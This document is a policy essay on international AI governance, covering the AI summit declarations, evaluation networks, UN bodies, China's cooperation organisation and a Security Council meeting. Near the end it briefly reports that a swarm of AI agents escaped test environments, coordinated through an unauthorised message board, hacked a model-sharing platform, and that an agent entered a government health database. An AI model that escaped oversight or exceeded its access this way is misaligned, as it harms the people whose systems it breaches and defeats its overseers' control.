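The two leaders might also agree to something that suits them and nobody else. On the morning of the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). Xi did not seem to agree, saying later that day that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). But if Trump had been right about China, the two countries with the most influence over frontier AI would have been cooperating to leave it unregulated.

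The two countries could also do the opposite and regulate in a way that keeps others behind. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, see preventing misuse by non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists, as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. One obvious way to prevent such misuse is to stop companies from publishing the weights of their strongest models. This might well make the world safer, but it would also take away the best free models from countries that cannot build their own, while American and Chinese companies went on selling access. There is no sign of such a bargain yet, and Moonshot published its latest weights in November. The effect of a future deal on other countries would depend partly on whether its limits apply to what the two countries build for themselves or only to what they share.

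### Whether wider talks would do better

Defenders of a two-power deal can reply that broader talks have not bound either country. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which left each to write its own rules, and both attend the UN's talks on AI. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). As long as he holds that position, inviting India or Brazil into the negotiations will not produce a treaty that limits American developers.

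This is a good reason for the two powers to talk without waiting for a coalition, but a weaker reason to exclude other countries, since the talks have not bound either power so far. An incident channel is the easiest part to justify keeping bilateral, because the two governments can start using it without anyone else's consent. They could also pass its warnings to any country whose systems were at risk without including that country in the negotiations.

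## What happened as later AI summits admitted more countries

American opposition may explain why wide meetings have bound neither leading country. Another possible explanation is that any wide meeting produces weak texts, whoever is in the White House, because more governments have to accept the wording. The summits after Bletchley Park offer a rough test of the second explanation. South Korea hosted the next one in Seoul in May 2024, with Britain as co-organiser, and France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025. The fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

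In the first summit's Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries warned of catastrophic harm but required nothing of one another. The table compares the later texts, none of which is binding. They come from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

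| Text | Countries | US | China | UK | India | What it asks of signatories | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, leaders | 10 and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | No | Support safety institutes and cooperate on safety research | Not mentioned |
| Seoul, ministers | 27 and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Help to identify thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit | Weapons, and AI that evades human oversight |
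| Paris | 58, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No | Yes | Support projects on public interest AI, energy and jobs | Not mentioned |
| New Delhi | 90, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Take note of voluntary charters, platforms and guides | Not mentioned |

Other counts exist for Paris and New Delhi. For Paris, Law Gazette reported 60 national governments plus the two regional bodies. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put the New Delhi total at 88 countries and organisations on 21 February. Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* reported that three more then joined, and the Indian ministry's list now has 92.

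### Two texts in Seoul

The leaders of the ten countries and the EU that had agreed on testing at Bletchley met again at the Seoul summit, this time by video. Their declaration is short and mostly general. They wanted to address "the broad range of risks from AI" but did not name any of the severe ones.

The next day a larger group, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, issued a longer and much more specific statement. Adding countries therefore does not always weaken the text. The ministers recognised that a frontier model could help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, and that a model might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They accepted a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of such models, and planned to work out the thresholds at which the risks would become severe. They hoped to have proposals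 ready before the Paris summit.

This is weaker evidence for breadth than it looks. All ten of the leaders' countries also signed the ministers' statement, so the leaders had probably just left the detail to their ministers. China was invited to the ministers' day but did not sign, and neither did Brazil. Seoul showed that India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Kenya could agree with the United States about severe risks, but not that the United States and China could agree on anything that specific.

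The summit also produced promises from companies. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) describes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments as the first agreement among advanced AI companies from such a wide range of places, including North America, Europe, the Middle East and China. Each company promised to adopt a framework for managing the risks of its models and to present it in Paris. The commitments were voluntary, but many of the companies kept them, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. However, none presented its framework at the Paris summit itself, where the companies preferred to talk about innovation and launch products. The governments did less to keep their own promise, as the Paris statement contains no thresholds.

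### Two refusals in Paris

France wanted a different kind of summit, with President Emmanuel Macron presenting AI as an opportunity and a programme covering investment, culture, jobs and the environment. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part. CSIS judged that this made consensus much harder to reach but suited France's aim of attracting money. France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion.

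The signatories of the Paris statement launched a platform and incubator for public interest AI, meaning AI that serves social needs, and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use. They also planned a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. On safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", roughly the risk from false or manipulated content.

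China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria all signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

The US government gave no official reasons, Law Gazette reported. According to CSIS, it reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance's speech fits that account. He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). He told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

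Britain's complaint was nearly the opposite. Twycross (2025), a British minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the government had agreed with much of the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. But the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Downing Street also said that the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025), and "opportunity" sounds closer to Vance's objection.

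The United States refused to sign the statement, reportedly because it contained too much about international cooperation. Britain also refused, but said the statement had too little substance. A redraft that satisfied Britain would probably have been even less acceptable to the United States.

Safety campaigners were disappointed too. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, urged countries not to sign, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". CSIS reported that some European officials were considering asking for the summits to end, since the UN and other bodies were already working on AI.

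### From safety to impact in New Delhi

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and focused it on spreading AI's benefits, especially to poorer countries. The declaration's central promise is wider access to AI resources. To that end, the endorsing countries "take note of" a voluntary, non-binding Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. They treat a collection of successful AI projects, a network of scientific institutions and a handbook on training workers in much the same way. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages and never uses "risk" or "safety", although one passage recognises the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures".

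"We totally reject global governance of AI," said Kratsios (2026), the leader of the American delegation, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that governance had to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He welcomed the summits' shift in focus from safety to action to impact, but suspected that the change was mostly cosmetic, and he complained that the UN's talks on AI still had an atmosphere of fear. He also described new programmes at several US agencies to finance exports of American AI to developing countries, and said that a branch of the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers to help use it.

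The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which Brookings found noteworthy after the US refusal in Paris. Common Dreams, reporting before the list of endorsers came out, had expected another refusal. The endorsement is less surprising given that the New Delhi text omits the Paris signatories' support for new UN bodies on AI and their mentions of human rights, gender equality and diversity. The text requires so little of governments that one can endorse it in the same week that it rejects global governance.

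Britain also endorsed the later text, although it deals with hard questions about national security no better than the Paris statement did. Either Britain had other reasons for refusing to sign in Paris, or it had stopped insisting on better answers to those questions. The list of endorsers also includes Russia and Iran, but not Nigeria, which signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris.

### Did the extra countries weaken the texts?

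Between the ministers' meeting in Seoul and the summit in New Delhi, the number of countries more than tripled and the language about severe risks disappeared. US policy also changed during this period, because President Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit. The hosts' priorities, which Velasco and colleagues say have largely determined each summit's focus, changed too. Because these changes coincided, comparing the three summits cannot show whether admitting more countries caused the language about severe risks to disappear.

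Of the 27 countries behind the ministers' statement in Seoul, 21 also signed in Paris nine months later. They had already accepted language about weapons and loss of control, so their objections are unlikely to explain why it disappeared from the Paris text. Newcomers might have objected, but CSIS traces the change of theme to Macron. The strongest reported objection to the final text came from the United States, which had been at every summit.

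There is better evidence that breadth mattered in New Delhi, although the extra countries don't seem to have weakened the text through negotiation. EU governments received a draft on 10 February, nine days before the date on the declaration (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). The draft is almost identical to the final version, with a blank for the number of countries. Ten days later, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that there was already a huge consensus and "we are just trying to maximize the number". A host who wants as many countries as possible to join has good reason to write a text that nobody could object to. India seems to have preferred a longer list of countries to a stronger text.

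A summit declaration that changes subject has not necessarily become weaker. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, welcomed the Paris declaration's move away from the earlier emphasis on AI safety. A government that worries more about access to AI than about rogue models might welcome the same shift in the New Delhi text. But that text is weak on access too, because it obliges nobody to supply chips, models or money.

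Smaller meetings did not do noticeably better after January 2025. In Evian, for example, the G7 leaders mainly agreed to hold more talks. Because the US government opposed global rules, a summit of ten countries would probably also have failed to produce a strong text. Including more countries may well have made the outcome worse, but it is impossible to tell from the summits by how much.

### The network of safety institutes

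As the summits moved to other subjects, a group of government testing bodies kept working on how to evaluate models. In Seoul, the ten countries and the EU had said they aimed to connect their AI safety institutes, and the network began in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership is nearly the same as that of the Bletchley testing group, except that it includes Kenya, and Germany and Italy are represented only through the EU. Germany decided in June 2026 to create its own institute, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026).

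In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (see the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). This small group dropped "safety" from its name even though its membership had not grown, which is another reason to doubt that the word disappeared from the summit texts only because more countries took part.

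The work is technical. Suppose two institutes test the same model for hacking ability. One gives it software tools and a hundred attempts, while the other asks it once. Their scores will differ widely, and neither government can rely on the other's result. In San Diego the members agreed on eight principles to reduce such problems, set out in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. For example, evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They should also check models in several languages, because safeguards that work in one may fail in another.

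In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document tells outside organisations that test models how to choose suitable benchmarks, make results comparable, bring out a model's real abilities and keep proper records. Canada's institute added a paper advising evaluators to publish as much as possible, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or get round a model's safeguards. The network plans to work next on AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves and are harder to test than models that only answer questions.

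The guidance helps evaluators measure a dangerous ability, but it does not set a score at which a government should stop a release. That may be why the network has survived. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said a week before the New Delhi summit that the American institute would keep using the network to promote sound measurement and "U.S. interests". The US government evidently sees no conflict between using the network this way and rejecting global governance.

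The network is also narrow. Neither China nor India belongs to it, though it planned to meet at India's summit. If its methods become the normal way to test models, both countries will face standards they did not help write. Velasco and colleagues warned that a summit series that relied heavily on the network could make China feel excluded and less willing to take part.

### A core group and an open track

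In January 2025, a month before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues published a memo that proposed splitting the summits in two. They published it partly because they feared that the series would lose its focus. The group included researchers from Britain, North America and China, though not all of them agreed with every recommendation.

Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI, including cross-border risks. Countries would qualify based on criteria such as their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, expert talent and regulations. The memo lists 16 possible members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The leading AI companies would also take part, perhaps only as observers. Any political declaration would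 come mainly from this group.

Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would discuss how AI can serve the public interest. The memo argues that the split would let a small group reach decisions without excluding other countries from the summits. The two days at Bletchley had worked roughly this way, but under the memo's plan China and India would be in the smaller group.

The memo acknowledges that selective membership may look elitist, as if a few rich countries were deciding for everyone else, and that fair criteria are hard to agree on. It also notes that treating advanced AI separately could create artificial divisions within AI governance. The memo responds that the most capable systems pose distinct problems and that no other forum is devoted to them. It also proposes regular reviews of the membership criteria.

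The reviews would do little to change how the proposal distributes power. Only Track 1 members could bid to host a summit, and they would choose the host. A committee of Track 1 members would set the core agenda and could help decide which countries to invite to Track 2. Hosting would rotate between regions, but the suggested Track 1 list contains no African or Latin American country, so neither region would have an eligible host. Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria would be in Track 2, where countries would discuss AI's benefits, although a cyberattack by a rogue model could hit their banks as easily as any other country's.

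India would gain more than any other large digital market because it would sit in both tracks. That would address its complaint that one or two countries make the decisions, but only for India and not for other countries.

The proposal also treats the number of participants as the main obstacle to strong agreements, but the United States would be in Track 1 however few countries it included. Velasco and colleagues, writing before Vance's speech in Paris, partly concede this when they say that sustained political will matters more than any particular design. In New Delhi, a core group could still have kept severe risks on the agenda while the wider meeting discussed access, but it could not have made Kratsios agree to a threshold.

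The next summit is due in Geneva in June 2027, 16 months after New Delhi, whereas the memo recommends annual meetings. The memo also recommends neutral venues, and Geneva clearly qualifies. But Switzerland is not on the suggested list for Track 1, so it could not have bid to host under the memo's rules.

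## What a body open to every state can and cannot do

The two-track plan that Velasco and colleagues proposed for the summits would need criteria for deciding which countries belong in the core group. The United Nations needs no such criteria because all 193 of its members may take part in its talks on AI. Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has about 50,000 people, will co-chair the next round. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, said at the first round in July 2026 that AI is too important for a few to shape, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

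### Two arguments from legitimacy

Barbados stated in 2026 that every state must have the chance to shape the rules. The moral argument for this is that whoever has to live with a rule should have a say in it. The other is a prediction that states obey rules less when they had no part in making them. Either could be true without the other. For example, leaving a small island state out of a negotiation may be unfair, but the state may still comply in full because it depends on access to American chips.

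In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the first sense if it has the right to rule, which they take to mean making rules and attaching penalties to breaking them or benefits to following them. It is legitimate in the second sense if people widely believe that it has this right. The moral argument depends on the first sense, while the prediction depends on the second because governments act on what they and their citizens believe.

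Buchanan and Keohane's test for an institution's right to rule is less favourable to universal membership than supporters of the UN might expect. They ask whether democratic states continue to consent to the institution, and whether it avoids serious human rights abuses, provides benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and roughly keeps to its own goals and procedures. Outsiders must also be able to find out what it does and challenge it, including on whom it answers to. Buchanan and Keohane do not think the consent of states is enough, since many governments do not represent their people and weak states often agree because refusing would leave them much worse off. They do not require global democracy, which they consider out of reach for now.

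A UN forum with 193 members could fail this test if a smaller group could achieve everything it did. A group of ten could pass if it explained its decisions and other democracies kept accepting its authority. But those democracies include India, Brazil and Indonesia, so a G7 rule that all three rejected would be unlikely to meet the test. An arrangement can also have the right to rule without being effective, or the reverse. For example, China's consent carries no special weight in the test, but no limit on frontier models would work without it.

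The evidence for the prediction about compliance is mixed. Some states refused to ratify Council of Europe conventions drafted without them, which supports it. But fear of penalties can evidently produce compliance without participation, as when TSMC obeyed the American rule on Huawei, on which Taiwan had no vote. Participation can also lead to very little compliance. Most of the states that adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics had not put its tools to use with the agency. Beliefs about legitimacy probably matter most when nobody can punish states for refusing, and the UN cannot punish them over AI.

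### The 118 countries outside

The best-known figure in this debate is that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN. It comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which also found that seven countries were party to all seven initiatives. The initiatives were the OECD's and the G20's AI principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, the Bletchley Declaration and the ministers' statement from Seoul.

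Those seven are the members of the G7, and no other country could have been party to all the texts, because one was open only to them. The advisory body left out regional initiatives, such as the African Union's, and the UN's own, such as UNESCO's recommendation, so the figure overstates how many countries have no part in any AI governance. But it may understate how many had no part in writing the texts, since a government can adhere to the OECD's principles years after others drafted them.

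India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, the four large digital markets, all signed the Bletchley Declaration, so none of them is among the 118. Their complaint is about how much influence they have when they take part, which a count of members cannot measure.

The count is also out of date. By that count, 75 countries belonged to at least one initiative, but 90 endorsed the New Delhi declaration in 2026, so at least about 15 were newcomers. However, the text had barely changed since India circulated it, so endorsing it gave them little say.

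### How the UN built a panel and a forum

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members committed to a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The General Assembly created both on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus, with no state asking for a vote. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, Iraq said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" but still wanted "robust capacity-building", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

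The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise existing research in an annual report. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported that the Secretary-General chose them from more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly then appointed them for three years from 12 February 2026. They serve as individuals, not as delegates of their governments, but doubts about their independence remain. Ukraine had "serious reservations" about a Russian-nominated expert who, it said, manages a leading state-owned bank. Britain urged the panel to publish its procedures for weighing evidence and handling disagreements (see the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*).

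The panel wrote its first report in three months. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also led the scientific report that the Bletchley countries commissioned, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the panel's finding that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. The panel also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. The co-chairs chose not to recommend any policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. A government without its own AI experts can therefore learn about the dangers from the panel, but has to look elsewhere for advice on how to respond.

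The other new body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had spent six months consulting governments and other groups, who sent more than 1,500 written submissions. More than half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that 163 national delegations attended, so 30 UN members sent nobody. Companies, academics and civil society groups also took part. Ministers and other heads of delegation made statements, and each of four themes had a plenary session: opportunities, unequal access, safety, and human rights and oversight.

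Governments did not negotiate a text in Geneva. The co-chairs wrote an 18-page summary instead and published it on 8 September. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI holds great promise, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
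- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, need attention throughout an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

These are the co-chairs' impressions, and the third looks too generous. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, notes that the statement by the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. Neither did Japan's or Türkiye's. The scholars think universal access to AI is the theme most likely to lead to commitments.

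The written submissions support the same conclusion, since governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. In a forum where every government has an equal voice, access will probably take up more of the agenda than the risks of frontier models. Rich countries may see that as a distraction, but it is also what one would expect if most of the world's governments were setting the agenda. Egriselda López, one of the co-chairs, described many of them as "eager to finally have a say" (United Nations, *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

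### A vote that the United States lost

The United States let the 2025 resolution pass without a vote. That same day it cast the only vote against a separate text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, so it was willing to object alone. It presumably did not yet see the panel as much of a threat.

When the 40 names proposed for the panel came before the Assembly in February 2026, the American representative demanded a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should return to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote,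 but absences are common in the Assembly and do not necessarily signal opposition.

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so the Assembly could create a scientific body over the objection of the United States, which has three-quarters of the computing power. G7 meetings and AI summits work by agreement, so American opposition would probably have blocked the proposal there. But the vote did not give the panel access to American laboratories. Experts at a Brookings discussion in July complained that outsiders can see little of how AI companies manage risks internally, beyond what the companies choose to publish.

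The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to the Geneva meeting, where she argued for policies that support development and for treating industry as a full partner, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*.

China backs the UN process and wants it to concentrate on development. After the February vote, its representative urged the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. China gives up little by taking this position, because help with skills and infrastructure does not restrict Chinese developers and may win them customers.

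### China's organisation in Shanghai

China is also building its own institution. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, ten days after the UN Dialogue opened. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The signatories include Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

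Eight more countries followed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November the organisation had 38 founding members. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first to ratify and would keep working to get the organisation running, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. So the organisation has members and a host city but is not yet in operation.

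The agreement describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance. Guo described it more narrowly, saying it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. Neither account mentions thresholds, tests or inspections.

Participants in the Brookings discussion thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments. They observed that Chinese companies had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than Chinese diplomats had by making promises. Their claim that the organisation had few African participants is hard to reconcile with the ten African countries that had already signed, but they were right that no Western country had joined.

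Chinese officials invite every country to join, but for now the organisation resembles a broad coalition that one leading country started and hosts. Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, is similar in that respect, and some of the experts worried that the two would divide AI governance into rival camps. But countries do not have to choose yet. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed China's agreement three weeks later.

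### Binding, inspecting and paying

The UN Charter gives the General Assembly authority over the UN's own budget and organisation, but on nearly everything else it can only make recommendations. Resolution 79/325 could therefore create a panel and a forum, but it could not oblige a developer in California or Beijing to test a model. The next Dialogue's co-chairs have to consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas", according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These understandings would feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, but would not be binding.

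Türkiye has called for a UN convention on AI, which would bind the states that ratified it. The UN's cybercrime convention suggests how long this would take. The Assembly decided to start negotiations in December 2019, adopted the text in December 2024 and opened it for signature in October 2025. The convention then needed 40 ratifications to take effect. An AI convention would not bind the United States or China unless they ratified it, and by the panel's figures those two countries have about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The other members could still agree on conditions for models sold in their own markets, but they do not need the UN for that.

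Inspection would require even more consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear sites because governments have signed agreements allowing it. No state has signed anything similar for data centres or models. The UN panel works from existing research and has no right to examine a model or see a company's records.

Money is the third limit. One speaker in Geneva said that Africa attracted 3 percent of global investment in data centres in 2024 and that 5G networks covered 12 percent of its population in 2025, against 70 percent in Asia and the Pacific, according to a United Nations transcript. UN agencies offer much help, but most of it is information. A UNESCO official told the meeting that 66 UN bodies ran 623 initiatives to build AI capacity. These included 508 tools and 498 research products, but training and reporting on results came to only 152, according to an automatic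 transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* (one initiative can count in more than one category). Secretary-General António Guterres asked at the New Delhi summit for a $3 billion fund for developing countries. That is nearly as much as the UN's regular budget for 2026, so the money would have to come from willing governments and companies.

### The Security Council and the veto

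The part of the UN that can bind every member is a small group, the 15-seat Security Council. If it decides that something threatens international peace, it can order all 193 states to act and can impose sanctions on those that refuse. A decision needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain).

France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened a ministerial meeting on frontier AI on 23 September 2026. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI fell within the Council's remit because it makes expertise useful for cyber, chemical and biological attacks easier to obtain.

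Recent events supported the case for a meeting. Earlier that month the UN panel had described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day the Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

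Bengio asked the Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic largely agreed with him. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and fast incident reporting. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, as well as ways for states to assess frontier models and verify compliance (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned against letting such talks "drift toward global governance", while China's ambassador took the opposite position.

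The United States or China could veto any Security Council resolution that set binding limits on frontier models, and Kratsios's warning suggests that the United States would. Even if both accepted a rule, either could later block sanctions against itself for breaking it. The Council is therefore better suited to rules that restrict actors other than its permanent members. In 2004 it unanimously required every state to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other non-state actors. Amodei's proposed ban could follow that model, because it would not require the permanent members to give up anything they say they want.

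The 2004 resolution also shows why this route would not satisfy Chandrasekhar's demand for a coalition. India, which was not on the Council then, objected to 15 states legislating for everyone. None of the four large digital markets has a permanent seat today. In August 2025, according to the United Nations, Japan told the General Assembly, speaking also for Brazil, Germany and India, that Council reform was urgent and that the session's talks on it had not produced "any substantial outcomes".

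### How slow the UN has been

Critics say universal bodies cannot keep up with AI. The UN took 21 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to the first Dialogue, which is slow, but another process took longer.

| Process | Starting point | First result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Statement of intent, May 2024 | Launch, November 2024 | 6 months |
| China's AI organisation | Proposal, July 2025 | Signed agreement, July 2026 | 12 months |
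| UN Global Dialogue | Commitment, September 2024 | First meeting, July 2026 | 21 months |
| US-China incident channel | First government talks, May 2024 | Announcement, September 2026 | 28 months |

These are different kinds of result, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the number of countries is only one cause of delay. Two governments that distrusted each other took longer to announce a channel than 193 took to set up a forum, although neither the channel nor the forum limits what anyone may build.

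Negotiating the 2025 resolution took more than half of the UN's 21 months, and choosing the panel took less than six months more. The panel then worked faster, publishing its brief on AI agents about two months after the Hugging Face attack it described. UN agencies can also move fast when they choose a small group. The International Telecommunication Union launched a commission of about 44 leaders and executives on 2 July 2026, and the commission first met six days later.

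The UN process looks much slower when compared with model releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 four weeks before the Dialogue met, and a better model, Fable 5.1, was on sale a week before the co-chairs published their summary. The panel estimates that the length of task that agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grew by a factor of 8 to 38 during the UN's 21 months of preparation.

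The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the Assembly has not yet authorised a third. By May 2027, on the same estimate, agents will handle tasks roughly three to six times as long as they did in July 2026. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says the main difficulty is getting every country beyond the lowest common denominator. The pace of the technology adds to that difficulty, because a threshold set at a particular test score could be obsolete before 193 governments had agreed on it. Definitions and reporting formats go out of date more slowly. The common definition of an AI incident that Bengio asked for would still be useful if the UN took two years to agree on it.

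## Coalitions that leave out the United States and China

Governments that find the UN too slow and do not want to wait for the United States or China can act with whichever countries are willing. Norway and Finland tried this in September 2026 with their "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models." It is the closest anyone has come to the coalition of nations that Chandrasekhar wanted at Bletchley, although India did not sign it at launch.

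### How Norway and Finland gathered 20 countries

In the second week of September, Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, warned publicly about how fast AI was developing. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared AI companies to arms makers, telling the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported on 16 September that he was in close contact with foreign colleagues and prepared to discuss AI at the UN General Assembly. Five days later, he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the call with 20 other leaders.

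The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, report serious incidents to one another and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

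Only a government can make a test mandatory, but the signatories addressed their demand for mandatory testing to companies and did not promise to pass a law. They also did not ask anyone to slow down, although Støre said in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) that development must go at a pace that lets people keep control. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reports that an interviewer asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a call would change. He admitted it was a fair question, but said Norway had little choice except to use every diplomatic means it had, because a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier.

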